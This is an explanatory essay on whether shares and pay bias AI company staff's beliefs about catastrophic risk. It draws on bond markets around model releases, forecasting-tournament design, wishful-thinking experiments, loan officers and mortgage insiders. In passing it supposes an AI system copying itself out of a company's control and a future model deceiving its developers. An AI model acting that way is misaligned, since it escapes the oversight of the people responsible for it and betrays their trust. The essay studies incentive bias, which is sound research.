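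It is also hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expect transformative AI to go well or badly. In Chow and colleagues' model, raising the chance that it causes extinction from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Share prices might help, since extinction risk should lower them, but fast growth can lower them too by making investors discount future profits more heavily.

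Evidence that fear of death reduces saving comes mostly from studies of individuals. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a few studies that found people saved less if they thought nuclear war was likely, but consider this evidence weak.

Fear of smaller disasters could have the opposite effect. Someone who fears losing her job or her home, but expects to live, has a reason to save more. If investors worried about both extinction and a severe depression, the effects of the two fears on bond prices could cancel out.

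A trader who thinks rates are too low can bet on them rising, but he profits only if other investors come to share his view before the catastrophe. If an AI takeover happened overnight, he would never collect. Borrowing avoids this problem, but few people can borrow much for 30 years at the rate the US government pays.

Other economists doubt the argument's claim about growth. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker points out that growth brings better products as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something far better in 2040 than it does now, people might save more, which would lower rates.

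Caleb Maresca reaches a similar result in a different way. In his model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. The gains go largely to owners of risky assets such as shares, and the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer.

### Bonds around AI model releases

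*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bonds moved around new model releases. The 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. If investors took each release as a sign of faster AI progress, then by Chow and colleagues' argument, yields (the interest rates on the bonds) should have risen.

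They fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. To check whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates chosen at random from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release. With a 30-day window the figure was 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

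They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website where users predict when general AI will arrive. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the predicted date moved closer, and didn't rise around the other 13. Dropping any single release made little difference, though dropping certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant.

Under the study's simple model, reduced fear of extinction is an implausible explanation for the whole fall in yields, though *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the study, offered it as one possibility. Each release would have had to lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of an abundance so great that money stopped mattering, by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over 30 releases. Investors would have had to start out expecting at least a 3% chance every year,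 which is about 60% over 30 years.

Andrews and Farboodi also test this directly. Ordinary bonds and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should move their prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. Something other than extinction risk must have changed, possibly inflation expectations, though fear of extinction might have changed too.

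The fall in yields has several rival explanations. Maresca's model fits it, and so does the idea that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save most of the gain. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this in the price of insurance against a US government default, which mostly didn't move with the releases.

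In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields rose around the release of AI models that anyone can download and fell around the release of those that companies keep closed. Investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody has shown that bond prices give a usable estimate of extinction risk.

### Scoring forecasts before the catastrophe

Researchers have also tried to find questions that tournaments can settle before a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes groups of early warning events, each closely connected to the long-run danger but not to the other events in the group. For example, a tournament might ask whether an AI system will copy itself out of a company's control by 2028, and score the answers in 2029.

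Scoring forecasts of a warning event doesn't test how likely the forecaster thinks it is to lead to catastrophe. Suppose she thinks the warning event has a 40% chance of happening, that extinction would follow half the time, and that extinction can't happen without it. Her estimate of extinction is then 20%. The tournament can check the 40%, but nobody can score the 50%, so she can report a lower number there without penalty.

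Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters without waiting for the event. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person for how close they come to the other team's median forecast. If the other team's median for extinction is 20%, someone who said 0% loses money right away, whether or not the world survives. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other team to look for the truth will look for it too.

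In one experiment on reciprocal scoring, forecasters were randomly assigned to different payment methods on questions with checkable answers. Those under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no reward for accuracy. In a second experiment, elite forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

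The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results promising but notes that the first experiment's set-up differed from true reciprocal scoring. The second experiment could show only how the method works in practice, because nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy.

The method can also reward people for agreeing on a bad answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. Careful research would lead each of them to 500 million. But if all three skip the research and say zero, they also win, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The problem goes away if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research and expect to reach the same answer as her.

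A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic has a reason to copy its optimism. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose guarding against this by choosing forecasters with strong records, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions correctly.

Secret information causes a further problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact should use it. But an AI company employee who has seen alarming tests of an unreleased model scores better by ignoring them if outsiders have no access to the tests.

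*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced a scoring method designed to protect minority opinions. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. One proposed government indemnity scheme for AI companies would use this method to collect expert estimates of risk.

Suppose a survey asks an AI company's staff whether the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. On average they predict that 15% of their colleagues will say yes, but 30% do. Since "yes" is twice as common as predicted, those who said yes score the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Those who said no score the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 85, or about −0.19. All staff also earn points for predicting their colleagues' answers accurately.

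This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A worried employee expects more worry among the staff than her colleagues do. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and scores best on average by answering "yes", even if she believes most people disagree with her.

Prelec's proof assumes a very large group whose members start from the same background assumptions. A small safety team could agree in advance on what to say. Even when the truth serum works perfectly, it can only reveal what people sincerely think. If owning $40 million in shares has lowered a safety lead's estimate from 15% to 5% without her noticing, she will honestly answer no, and her answer will be treated like any other honest one.

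## Experiments on whether a stake changes belief

Questioning the safety lead could not reveal whether owning $40 million in shares had lowered her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, because nobody knows what she would have thought without the shares. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random. If people who gain from high prices then predict higher prices than people who gain from low ones, the stake must have changed their beliefs, or at least their answers.

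### Two explanations of wishful thinking

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, propose that people hold whatever beliefs best balance the pleasure of expecting a good future, even mistakenly, against the worse decisions that false beliefs cause.

A little optimism is usually worth having in this model, because small errors do very little damage. The Brier score also penalizes small errors lightly. A forecaster who shades her estimate by 1 percentage point worsens her average score by 0.0001. Shading it by 10 points might be ten times as comforting, but it worsens her score by 0.01, which is a hundred times as much.

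If this is right, people should become more realistic when mistakes get more expensive. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, describes a rival model in which the expense makes no difference, because wishes distort beliefs without any weighing of costs. A person's belief in an outcome s is

q(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψf(s))

Here p(s) is the probability she would give if she didn't care what happened, and f(s) is what the outcome is worth to her. ψ measures how optimistic she is. It is zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

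When the only outcomes are survival and catastrophe, the formula multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor. Lowering the safety lead's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1% raises the odds of survival from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, a factor of about 5.2. The same factor would lower an honest estimate of 50% to 16%. Doubling her stake would square the factor and lower her 5% estimate to about 0.2%.

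But people without shares also want to survive. Suppose that survival is worth 100 to her and the shares are worth 10. If the wish to live would lower an unbiased estimate of extinction risk from 20% to 5% in someone without shares, adding the shares would lower it only to 4.3%. In Mayraz's model, then, pay would account for little of the wishful thinking about extinction. Shares should have more influence on her beliefs about a smaller disaster that would bankrupt the company but that she would almost certainly survive, because they make up much more of what she could lose.

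The two models also differ on who in a company would be most biased. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a junior employee whose opinion changes nothing can hold a lot of comforting optimism, because being wrong does her almost no harm. A chief executive whose mistake could kill him should see the danger more clearly. In Mayraz's model, the harm a mistake could do him doesn't reduce his bias, and his larger stake makes him more biased than she is.

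### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz tested the models on 145 Oxford students, leaving out anyone who studied economics, finance or business. Each student saw 12 charts of wheat prices, which were really rescaled old share prices, and predicted the price on a later day. In half the sessions the students played farmers, who would sell wheat at that price, and in the other half they played bakers, who would have to buy it.

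In the baseline sessions, a student gained or lost £1 for every £1,000 by which the price differed, and could earn up to £1 more for an accurate prediction. One chart, picked at random at the end, determined the student's pay.

On average, the farmers' predictions were £452 higher than the bakers'. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 5,000 experiments. But the effect was small: the gap was about 4% of the possible price range, which ran from £4,000 to £16,000, and the students' roles explained less than 2% of the variation in predictions for the same chart.

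The true difference in belief may have been larger than the gap in predictions. A cautious farmer has a reason to predict a low price, since she then collects the accuracy bonus if her wheat sells badly, and a cautious baker has a reason to predict a high price. Thirteen students admitted afterwards that they had skewed their predictions, and Mayraz left them out of the main result. Including them lowers the gap to £390.

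In both models the bias grows with the size of the stake and with how uncertain people are. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model it also shrinks in proportion to the reward for accuracy. To test this, Mayraz ran some sessions with a maximum bonus of £2 or £5 instead of £1. The model predicts that the gap would fall to a half and a fifth of its size at £1, but it rose from £298 to about £560 and £645. The rise could easily be chance, but the data don't fit the predicted fall.

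As both models predict, the gap was larger when students were less sure. It was £635 on the six charts they felt least sure about and £269 on the other six.

The gap was £613 among students who thought prices can be predicted and £292 among those who thought prices can't, though with so few students this difference may be chance. If students had named the price they were hoping for because they thought the task was hopeless, the gap should have been largest among those who thought prices can't be predicted.

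Other researchers have struggled to find the same effect. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to replicate Mayraz's result and found apparent pessimism instead. It also cites an experiment by Coutts that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and one by Barron that found no sign of it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) pooled the results of many studies and found that people tend to predict the outcome they want, but the studies didn't show that people also give it a higher probability, which is what surveys about AI risk usually ask for.

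A related idea is that having a stake in an event makes it seem more likely, whether the event is good or bad. Vosgerau (2010) argued in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* that people mistake their arousal for a sign of how likely the event is. De Molière and Harris couldn't reproduce the effect of stakes in 2016, and their pooled data favoured no effect.

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) reported five experiments in which people's beliefs moved towards what they wanted. They argue that people treat the difference between how they feel and how they expected to feel as evidence. Borghi and Shankar (2025) rechecked the work in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*. The results of the first three experiments held up when they added back participants who had failed attention checks. They couldn't find the data for the fourth, and could reproduce only part of the fifth.

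### Threats of shocks and losses

Most earlier experiments offered people a chance to win money. Engelmann and colleagues thought that fear might be a stronger motive than hope, so they threatened people with something unpleasant.

In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock a few seconds later, at a strength they had earlier rated between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers did not affect the shock, and they could earn money for accuracy. They were right about 72% of the time when the pattern was safe and 69% when it was dangerous.

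The other experiments took place online and used money. The table shows how much less accurate people were when the correct answer was bad news for them.

| What was at stake | People | Task | Loss of accuracy when the truth was unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 60 | Direction of one tilted pattern | 4 points |
| Losing money | 221 | Direction of one tilted pattern | 17 points |
| Losing money | 426 | Overall direction of eight patterns in a row | 4 points |
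| Losing money | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 points |
| Money described as a loss | 300 | Direction of one tilted pattern | 14 points |
| The same money described as a gain | 300 | Direction of one tilted pattern | −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, people were right 78% of the time when the truth was harmless and 70% when it was threatening. Guessing would be right half the time, so the threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by almost a third.

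In the shock experiment, as in Mayraz's, the bias was stronger when the evidence was unclear. It was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. AI developers would have little room for wishful thinking about a test in which their model plainly helps someone build a weapon, but much more when judging whether a future model will deceive them.

Larger rewards for accuracy mostly did not reduce the bias. In the second experiment, raising the bonus from 10p to £8 left the bias at about 17 points, although people took longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder. The dot task was different because people could improve their evidence by counting. The large bonus reduced bias among those who said they counted some of the time, but not among those who never counted. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and had little bias.

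These results count against Brunnermeier and Parker's idea that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the losses it causes. They also suggest that paying AI staff to estimate risk accurately would help only if extra effort could get them better evidence. A researcher could run more tests on a finished model, but it is harder to see what evidence she could gather to settle whether AI will cause extinction by 2050.

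The size of the threat affected people's bias less than either model predicts. People felt more anxious when they could lose £5 than when they could lose 10p, but their bias was only about 3 points larger, and that difference could be due to chance.

People differed in their bias, and the differences were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two halves of the trials. Some people consistently leaned towards bad news. People who said they often expect the worst tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was weak. If safety teams attract such people, this could partly offset the effect of their shares.

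The fifth experiment presented the same expected payout as either losses or gains. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good pattern appeared. Both groups saw 32 patterns and could expect to finish with £8, but those facing losses showed wishful thinking, while those hoping for gains were slightly pessimistic.

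The pessimism may have come from hedging. Someone who says she saw the worthless pattern collects an accuracy bonus if she is right, which partly makes up for the disappointment. The pessimism mostly disappeared among people who said they enjoyed taking risks, who had less reason to hedge. Hedging could also explain Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez's result, in which case their participants reported gloomier beliefs than they held.

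### Whether equity is a hope or a fear

Equity can resemble either version of the fifth experiment. A recent hire whose options let her buy shares at today's price owns nothing of value yet and can only gain. Her options should cause little wishful thinking, going by Engelmann and colleagues' results. An early employee may already think of $40 million as hers and have promised part of it to her family. If a two-month delay would cut the share price, she faces a loss, and believing that the delay is unnecessary would relieve her anxiety about it.

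Both of them would also die in a catastrophe, and so would everyone without shares. If a threat of losing 10p biases people about as much as a threat of losing £5, then adding shares to what someone would lose in an extinction might not change how likely she thinks extinction is. In the calculation from Mayraz's model, the shares also had a small effect, moving her estimate only from 5% to 4.3%.

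Equity should therefore most clearly affect beliefs about things that threaten the shares but little else, which might include whether a model needs more testing, whether a regulator's complaint is justified, or whether a product will cause an accident that leads to lawsuits. Researchers could check this by surveying shareholders and non-shareholders about these risks and about extinction. If shares distort beliefs in the way these experiments suggest, and the two groups held similar views before some of them got shares, they should disagree more about the need for a delay than about the chance of extinction.

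A bias about whether to delay a release could still be dangerous. An employee who judges extinction risk accurately in general could approve the release that causes extinction if she wrongly believes that this particular model has been tested enough.

### Loan officers paid by volume

The students who judged tilted patterns had no professional training that might protect them from bias. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested bank loan officers in India, who typically had ten years of experience. The officers made 14,675 decisions on real applications for small-business loans. A bank had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which of the approved loans had gone bad.

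Cole and colleagues assigned the officers' pay schemes at random in each session. The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for rejecting an application. A volume scheme paid 20 rupees for every approved loan, repaid or not. A stricter scheme paid more for repaid loans and deducted 100 rupees for each default. An hour's session paid on average about one and a half times a typical officer's hourly wage.

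A loan officer on the volume scheme resembles an AI company employee whose shares rise with every release. The officer loses no pay for approving a bad loan, and the employee would keep any gains from a release that caused extinction, because no one would be left to take them back. However, the employee would die in the catastrophe, whereas a bad loan does not endanger the officer.

Volume pay clearly changed what the officers chose. They approved about 80% of applications under it, compared with 72% under the baseline scheme. They still turned some down, although each refusal cost them money. Cole and colleagues think the officers may have cared about their reputations.

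The officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The ratings didn't affect their pay, and the researchers told the officers that the experiment's staff would never review the ratings. This makes the ratings a reasonable guide to the officers' private views, though an officer might not have believed the promise.

Cole and colleagues write in their introduction that volume pay inflated the ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, or almost 5 points out of 100. Their detailed results show a smaller effect of 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, or 2 to 2.5 points. A second analysis compares the same officer's ratings under different pay schemes and adjusts for which loans he saw. Its estimate is within about 0.02 standard deviations of zero and is more precise than the first.

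Because pay was assigned at random, both analyses should give roughly the same answer. The inflation in the first could partly reflect which officers and loans happened to get volume pay, but the increase in approvals is about 8 points in both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pay changes professionals' choices and weak evidence that it changes their beliefs.

If volume pay did raise the ratings, wishful thinking is only one possible reason. An officer who reads an application less carefully will find fewer problems in it, although the officers read about as much under volume pay as under the baseline. He might also rate a loan higher to avoid looking foolish when he approves it. Cole and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

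The ratings predicted defaults under every scheme, so an officer may have rated everyone too generously and still ranked the riskier borrowers below the safer ones. AI staff who made the same kind of error could correctly identify the most dangerous of ten models while underestimating the danger of all ten. Their company would then test the right model first but might release it too soon.

In some sessions the officers had to wait three months for their bonuses. This reduced their effort in checking applications by 5% to 14%, because money in three months was worth less to them than money today. The delay also seemed to reduce the harm from volume bonuses. Loans approved for an immediate volume bonus each earned the bank about $166 less than baseline loans, compared with $55 less when the bonus was delayed, but this difference may be due to chance. Delayed pay is often proposed as a way to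 make bankers more careful, but this experiment showed more clearly that it weakened the incentive to check applications than that it reduced the harm from volume bonuses.

At the start, another group of officers on the stricter scheme received 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. If the skin-in-the-game argument is right, this should have made them more careful. Their approval rate was about 3 percentage points lower and they checked applications slightly more, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

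### Taking a client's side

A person can also have a stake through loyalty to an employer or client. Auditors are supposed to check a company's accounts impartially, but the company is also their customer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with someone who wanted a particular answer easily influenced people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

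The participants' private judgments matched their public statements, which suggests they believed what they said. A match would be weaker evidence if people gave the public answer first, since they might then repeat it in private to feel consistent.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) had earlier proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain the accounting scandals of the time. In this theory, professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Telling such auditors to be honest wouldn't help much, because they think they already are.

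The bias may have a cause other than wishful thinking. Mayraz discusses an older series of experiments in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and predicted how much money the judge would award. Both sides had the same evidence and could earn money for accuracy, but the plaintiffs predicted higher awards, and the disagreement stopped some pairs from settling. The plaintiffs may have believed what they wanted to believe, or they may have looked for arguments that would help their side while preparing to bargain, and later remembered those best.

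An AI company's staff could be biased in the second way without owning any shares. Someone who spends her week answering critics of her company's safety plan will know the arguments for the plan better than the arguments against it, and taking away her equity wouldn't change that. She might form a more balanced view if her job also required her to make the strongest case for delay.

### How optimism spreads through a group

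People in a company also influence one another. Bénabou (2013) uses a mathematical model in *Groupthink* to study when members of a group will ignore bad news together. In his model, one member's denial makes others more likely to deny bad news if it harms them, and less likely if it benefits them.

Suppose a test suggests that a company's new model is dangerous. If an employee's colleagues take the result seriously, they will probably fix the problem, so she can face the news without much distress. If they ignore it, the news is far worse for her, because nobody is dealing with a real danger. This gives her more reason to join them in explaining the result away, which makes the situation worse for the next person.

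Two companies with the same evidence could therefore settle into opposite beliefs, one realistic and the other in denial. The model also implies that realism or denial will spread from leaders to subordinates, because leaders' mistakes harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm leaders. If so, changing how a company pays its chief executive could affect the beliefs of staff whose own pay stayed the same. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction.

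Optimism can also spread among people who aren't in denial. In *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert and Bloomfield, 2009), 32 students traded made-up securities in groups of four. Each security was worth $50 plus two random numbers. In each group, two traders knew one number and two knew the other, so they had to learn about the missing number by watching each other trade.

For some securities, all four traders began with a long position, meaning that they gained if the value was high. For others, they began with a short position and gained if it was low. Their estimates of the true value after trading were, on average, $3.26 too high when they were long and $0.37 too low when they were short.

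Traders in the same group made similar errors, as one would expect if the bias was spreading between them. But most of the effect came from two of the eight groups, whose gaps between long and short were about $9 and $14. The average gap in the other six was about $1, and in two of those the gap was reversed.

A simpler card game with 74 students showed how the bias might spread. The students bet on whether the next card would be red or black, and received a 50-cent bonus if a particular colour came up. The first group knew roughly how many cards of each colour were in the deck. They estimated the chances accurately, but placed 69% of their money on the colour that earned the bonus.

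Other players had to estimate the chances from the first group's bets, stated beliefs, or both. Those who saw only the bets took them as evidence of what the first group knew, and overestimated the chance of the bonus colour by 5.5 percentage points. Those who saw the stated beliefs, with or without the bets, made almost no error on average.

A worried safety researcher may stay at an AI company because resigning would change nothing and cost her millions. A new recruit who sees her and dozens of other experts staying might conclude that they think the risk is low. He could end up more optimistic than any of them, even if nobody has engaged in wishful thinking and he hasn't yet received any shares.

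Anonymous polls of staff might prevent this, since players in the card game who saw the first group's stated beliefs weren't misled. But those beliefs were accurate. If shares or loyalty had already biased the experts, the recruit would pick up their bias from the poll.

### Differences between the laboratory and an AI company

The sums in these experiments were tiny. The bias was largest in Engelmann and colleagues' second experiment, where it cost people about 87p each in lost bonus, or roughly ten minutes' pay. A stake of $40 million might distort beliefs much more, but the experiments can't show how much. When Mayraz halved the students' stakes, the gap fell from £495 to £260, which fits his model, but he had too few students at the lower stakes to rule out chance. The model also can't hold at every scale, because with stakes a thousand times larger it would predict a gap of about £450,000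 on a chart that stops at £16,000.

Higher stakes also give people more reason to investigate, and Mayraz points out that better information reduces the bias along with the uncertainty. He suggests checking whether informed experts agree, because if they still disagree after studying a question, a lot of uncertainty must remain. AI risk is uncertain enough by this test to allow a lot of wishful thinking, since well-informed researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from below 1% to above 50%.

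Some of the experiments also gave people quick feedback, which AI staff don't get about extinction. Seybert and Bloomfield's traders learned the true value of each security after a minute of trading, but their prices were no more accurate in later rounds, which suggests that feedback alone doesn't remove the bias. A trader who overestimates a value can blame the other traders or bad luck, and the developer of a model that causes a minor accident could make similar excuses.

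The experiments also dealt mostly with events that were about as likely as not, such as a left or right tilt. Many insiders think catastrophe is unlikely, so a bias might change their estimates by only a few percentage points. But a drop of 4 points, about the size of the effect in the shock experiment, could take an estimate from 5% to 1% and make the danger look one-fifth as large.

Finally, the experimenters assigned the stakes, whereas AI staff chose theirs. In 1968, Knox and Inkster found that people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse once they had bet on it. The money they could win may have influenced them, but they may also have wanted to believe they were good judges of horses. An employee who turned down other jobs to join an AI company could have both motives, and selling her shares would remove only the financial one.

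## What finance professionals did with their own money and forecasts

Before the US housing crash of 2007–2009, many people on Wall Street earned large bonuses from mortgages that later went bad. They may have known a crash was coming and carried on for the money, in which case their pay affected their choices. Or they may have thought house prices would keep rising, either because their pay affected their beliefs or because something else misled them.

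Finance professionals' statements at the time don't show what they believed about the risks. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors it was hard "to even see a scenario" in which his unit would lose a dollar on its mortgage deals. He had a reason to reassure investors whether or not he believed this.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes that people in the mortgage business bought for themselves. A banker who sells bundles of mortgages gets his bonus whatever he privately thinks about house prices, but he gains nothing by pretending to be optimistic when he buys his own house. If he expects a crash, he should sell his holiday home, or at least not buy one.

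Finance professionals also had a lot to lose by misjudging house prices. The homes they bought cost $762,000 on average, more than twice the average yearly income on their mortgage forms. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by over 30%. A 30% fall on a $762,000 home is a loss of about $229,000.

### Four ways to show awareness of a crash

Securitisation means bundling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. The industry held its main conference in Las Vegas in January 2006, close to the peak in house prices, and 1,760 people registered. Cheng and colleagues selected 400 mid-level managers whose property records they could find, drawing names from the registration list, with extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. Most of these insiders were vice presidents or managing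 directors, and their work included judging what the mortgage bundles were worth.

The researchers compared the insiders with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing. One was 400 stock analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so a difference between them and the insiders wouldn't simply reflect a career in finance. The other was 400 lawyers of similar age in the same areas who didn't specialise in property.

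If the insiders saw the crash coming, they should have sold more homes than the other groups in 2004–2006, bought fewer, or made more money from their trades. They should also have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, because a crash would end their bonuses. The table shows the yearly figures summed over the boom.

| | Mortgage insiders | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 9 | 13 | 11 |
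| Second homes and moves to a dearer home, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Return from trading homes, 2000–2010, compared with never trading | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Price of homes bought in 2000–2003, as a multiple of income | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Price of homes bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The insiders failed all four tests: they sold the fewest homes, bought the most, lost the most by trading, and spent slightly more relative to their incomes than before the boom.

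The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when the insiders made 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, the analysts 7 and the lawyers 8. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that chance would produce a gap as large as the one with the analysts less than 1% of the time. The gap with the lawyers could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the insiders' and lawyers' trading results. So we can't conclude that the insiders understood housing worse than other wealthy people, but they don't seem to have understood it better, even though pricing mortgages was their job.

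The insiders were also less cautious where the danger was greater. Prices rose and fell much more in Los Angeles than in New York, and in 2004–2005 the insiders bought more than the analysts by a wider margin in Southern California. But that comparison includes only 52 people in California.

The insiders typically borrowed about 80% of the price of a house, as the other groups did, and they didn't favour states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. So they don't seem to have bought expecting a crash in which the bank would bear most of the loss. In 2007 and 2008 they sold the homes they had bought during the boom faster than the other groups did, and the sales came largely from people who had lost their jobs. This suggests that they had expected their high incomes to continue, rather than buying beach houses to enjoy for as long as the bonuses lasted.

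Cheng and colleagues couldn't see everything the insiders owned. Some may have bet against housing in the financial markets while buying homes, although such bets were difficult and expensive. The results are also averages, so a few people could have foreseen the housing crash while most of their colleagues didn't.

### Why sincere error doesn't show that pay caused it

The insiders put more of their own money into housing. Bankers who knowingly sold bad investments for the bonus would have kept theirs out, so sincere error explains the insiders' behaviour better than deceit does, at least on whether house prices would crash across the country.

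Finance professionals could still have been dishonest about particular products. Later lawsuits turned up emails in which people who put together bundles of loans called them garbage. A trader can think a bundle of loans is terrible and still expect rising house prices to prevent losses on it. In a summary of the study for the website VoxEU, Cheng, Raina and Xiong say their evidence doesn't contradict research showing that bad incentives led lenders to relax their standards. They think that if people on Wall Street went along with this, they did so without expecting a wider crash.

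The same combination could occur in an AI company. An engineer who owns shares in the company might know that the team rushed a safety test and approve the release anyway, because she sincerely believes that models of this kind are harmless. Her shares may have affected her decision to accept a poor test even if they didn't affect that belief.

The insiders' pay may have caused their optimism about housing, but the tests can't show this. Selling their homes in 2005 would have been evidence against the idea that bonuses distort beliefs. They didn't sell, so that explanation remains possible, but so do several others. They may have picked up their optimism from colleagues or customers. Some may have reasoned from the past, since prominent traders reportedly thought that house prices couldn't fall everywhere at once. Cheng and colleagues also allow that someone who processed all the available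 information rationally might have missed the bubble.

Another possibility is selection, since people who are enthusiastic about property may be more likely to go into mortgages. Cheng and colleagues add that firms with large stakes in mortgages may even prefer over-optimistic staff, because they are cheaper to motivate. Someone who thinks a bonus scheme will pay $500,000 will accept a lower salary than someone who expects $200,000. An AI company that pays in shares could attract optimists in the same way, since a candidate who expects the shares to triple will value the offer more than one who expects a catastrophe.

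The best clue about pay is a comparison among the 400 insiders, of whom 161 worked for firms that issued mortgage investments and 239 for firms that bought them. After adjustment, the sellers' home trading went about 6 percentage points worse than the buyers'. This would be consistent with an effect of pay if the sellers' bonuses depended more on the volume of deals. But the sellers may also have persuaded themselves while persuading customers, or, since jobs were not assigned at random, optimists may have been more likely to take sales jobs. When experimenters randomly assigned pay to the Indian loan officers, they found only weak evidence that it changed beliefs.

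### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Bank chief executives had far more money at stake than their mid-level managers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined 95 US banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. At the end of 2006, half of the chief executives held shares and options worth more than $35.6 million, and a typical holding was worth about eight years of total pay. James Cayne's holding at Bear Stearns was worth about $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld's at Lehman Brothers was worth about $910 million.

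More than three quarters of the bank chief executives that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied reported selling no shares in 2007 or 2008. US rules also required the executives to report any contracts that protected them against a fall in the share price, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for such contracts and found none. By the end of 2008, the executives had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares. The median loss was much lower, at $5.1 million, because a few very large losses pulled up the average.

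Banks whose CEOs had the most to lose did worse between July 2007 and December 2008, contrary to the skin-in-the-game argument. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how much each CEO would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. When this figure was one standard deviation higher, the bank's shares returned about 9.6 percentage points less over that period, after adjusting for the bank's size and other factors. The link was weaker and could be chance when they measured the CEO's stake as a percentage of the bank's shares. They found no reliable link between poor returns and large cash bonuses or options.

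Chief executives with large stakes may have taken risks that looked profitable for shareholders but turned out badly. If so, they misjudged the danger, and owning more shares didn't help them see it.

The bank chiefs' pay may still have been harmful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz asked whether the chiefs' interests differed from their shareholders', but shareholders can themselves gain from dangerous risks, because creditors and taxpayers bear much of the loss if a bank fails. Some of the earlier research they review suggests that tying pay more closely to the share price could make the financial system less stable. An AI company's chief executive could likewise serve the shareholders well and still take far too much risk with everyone else's lives.

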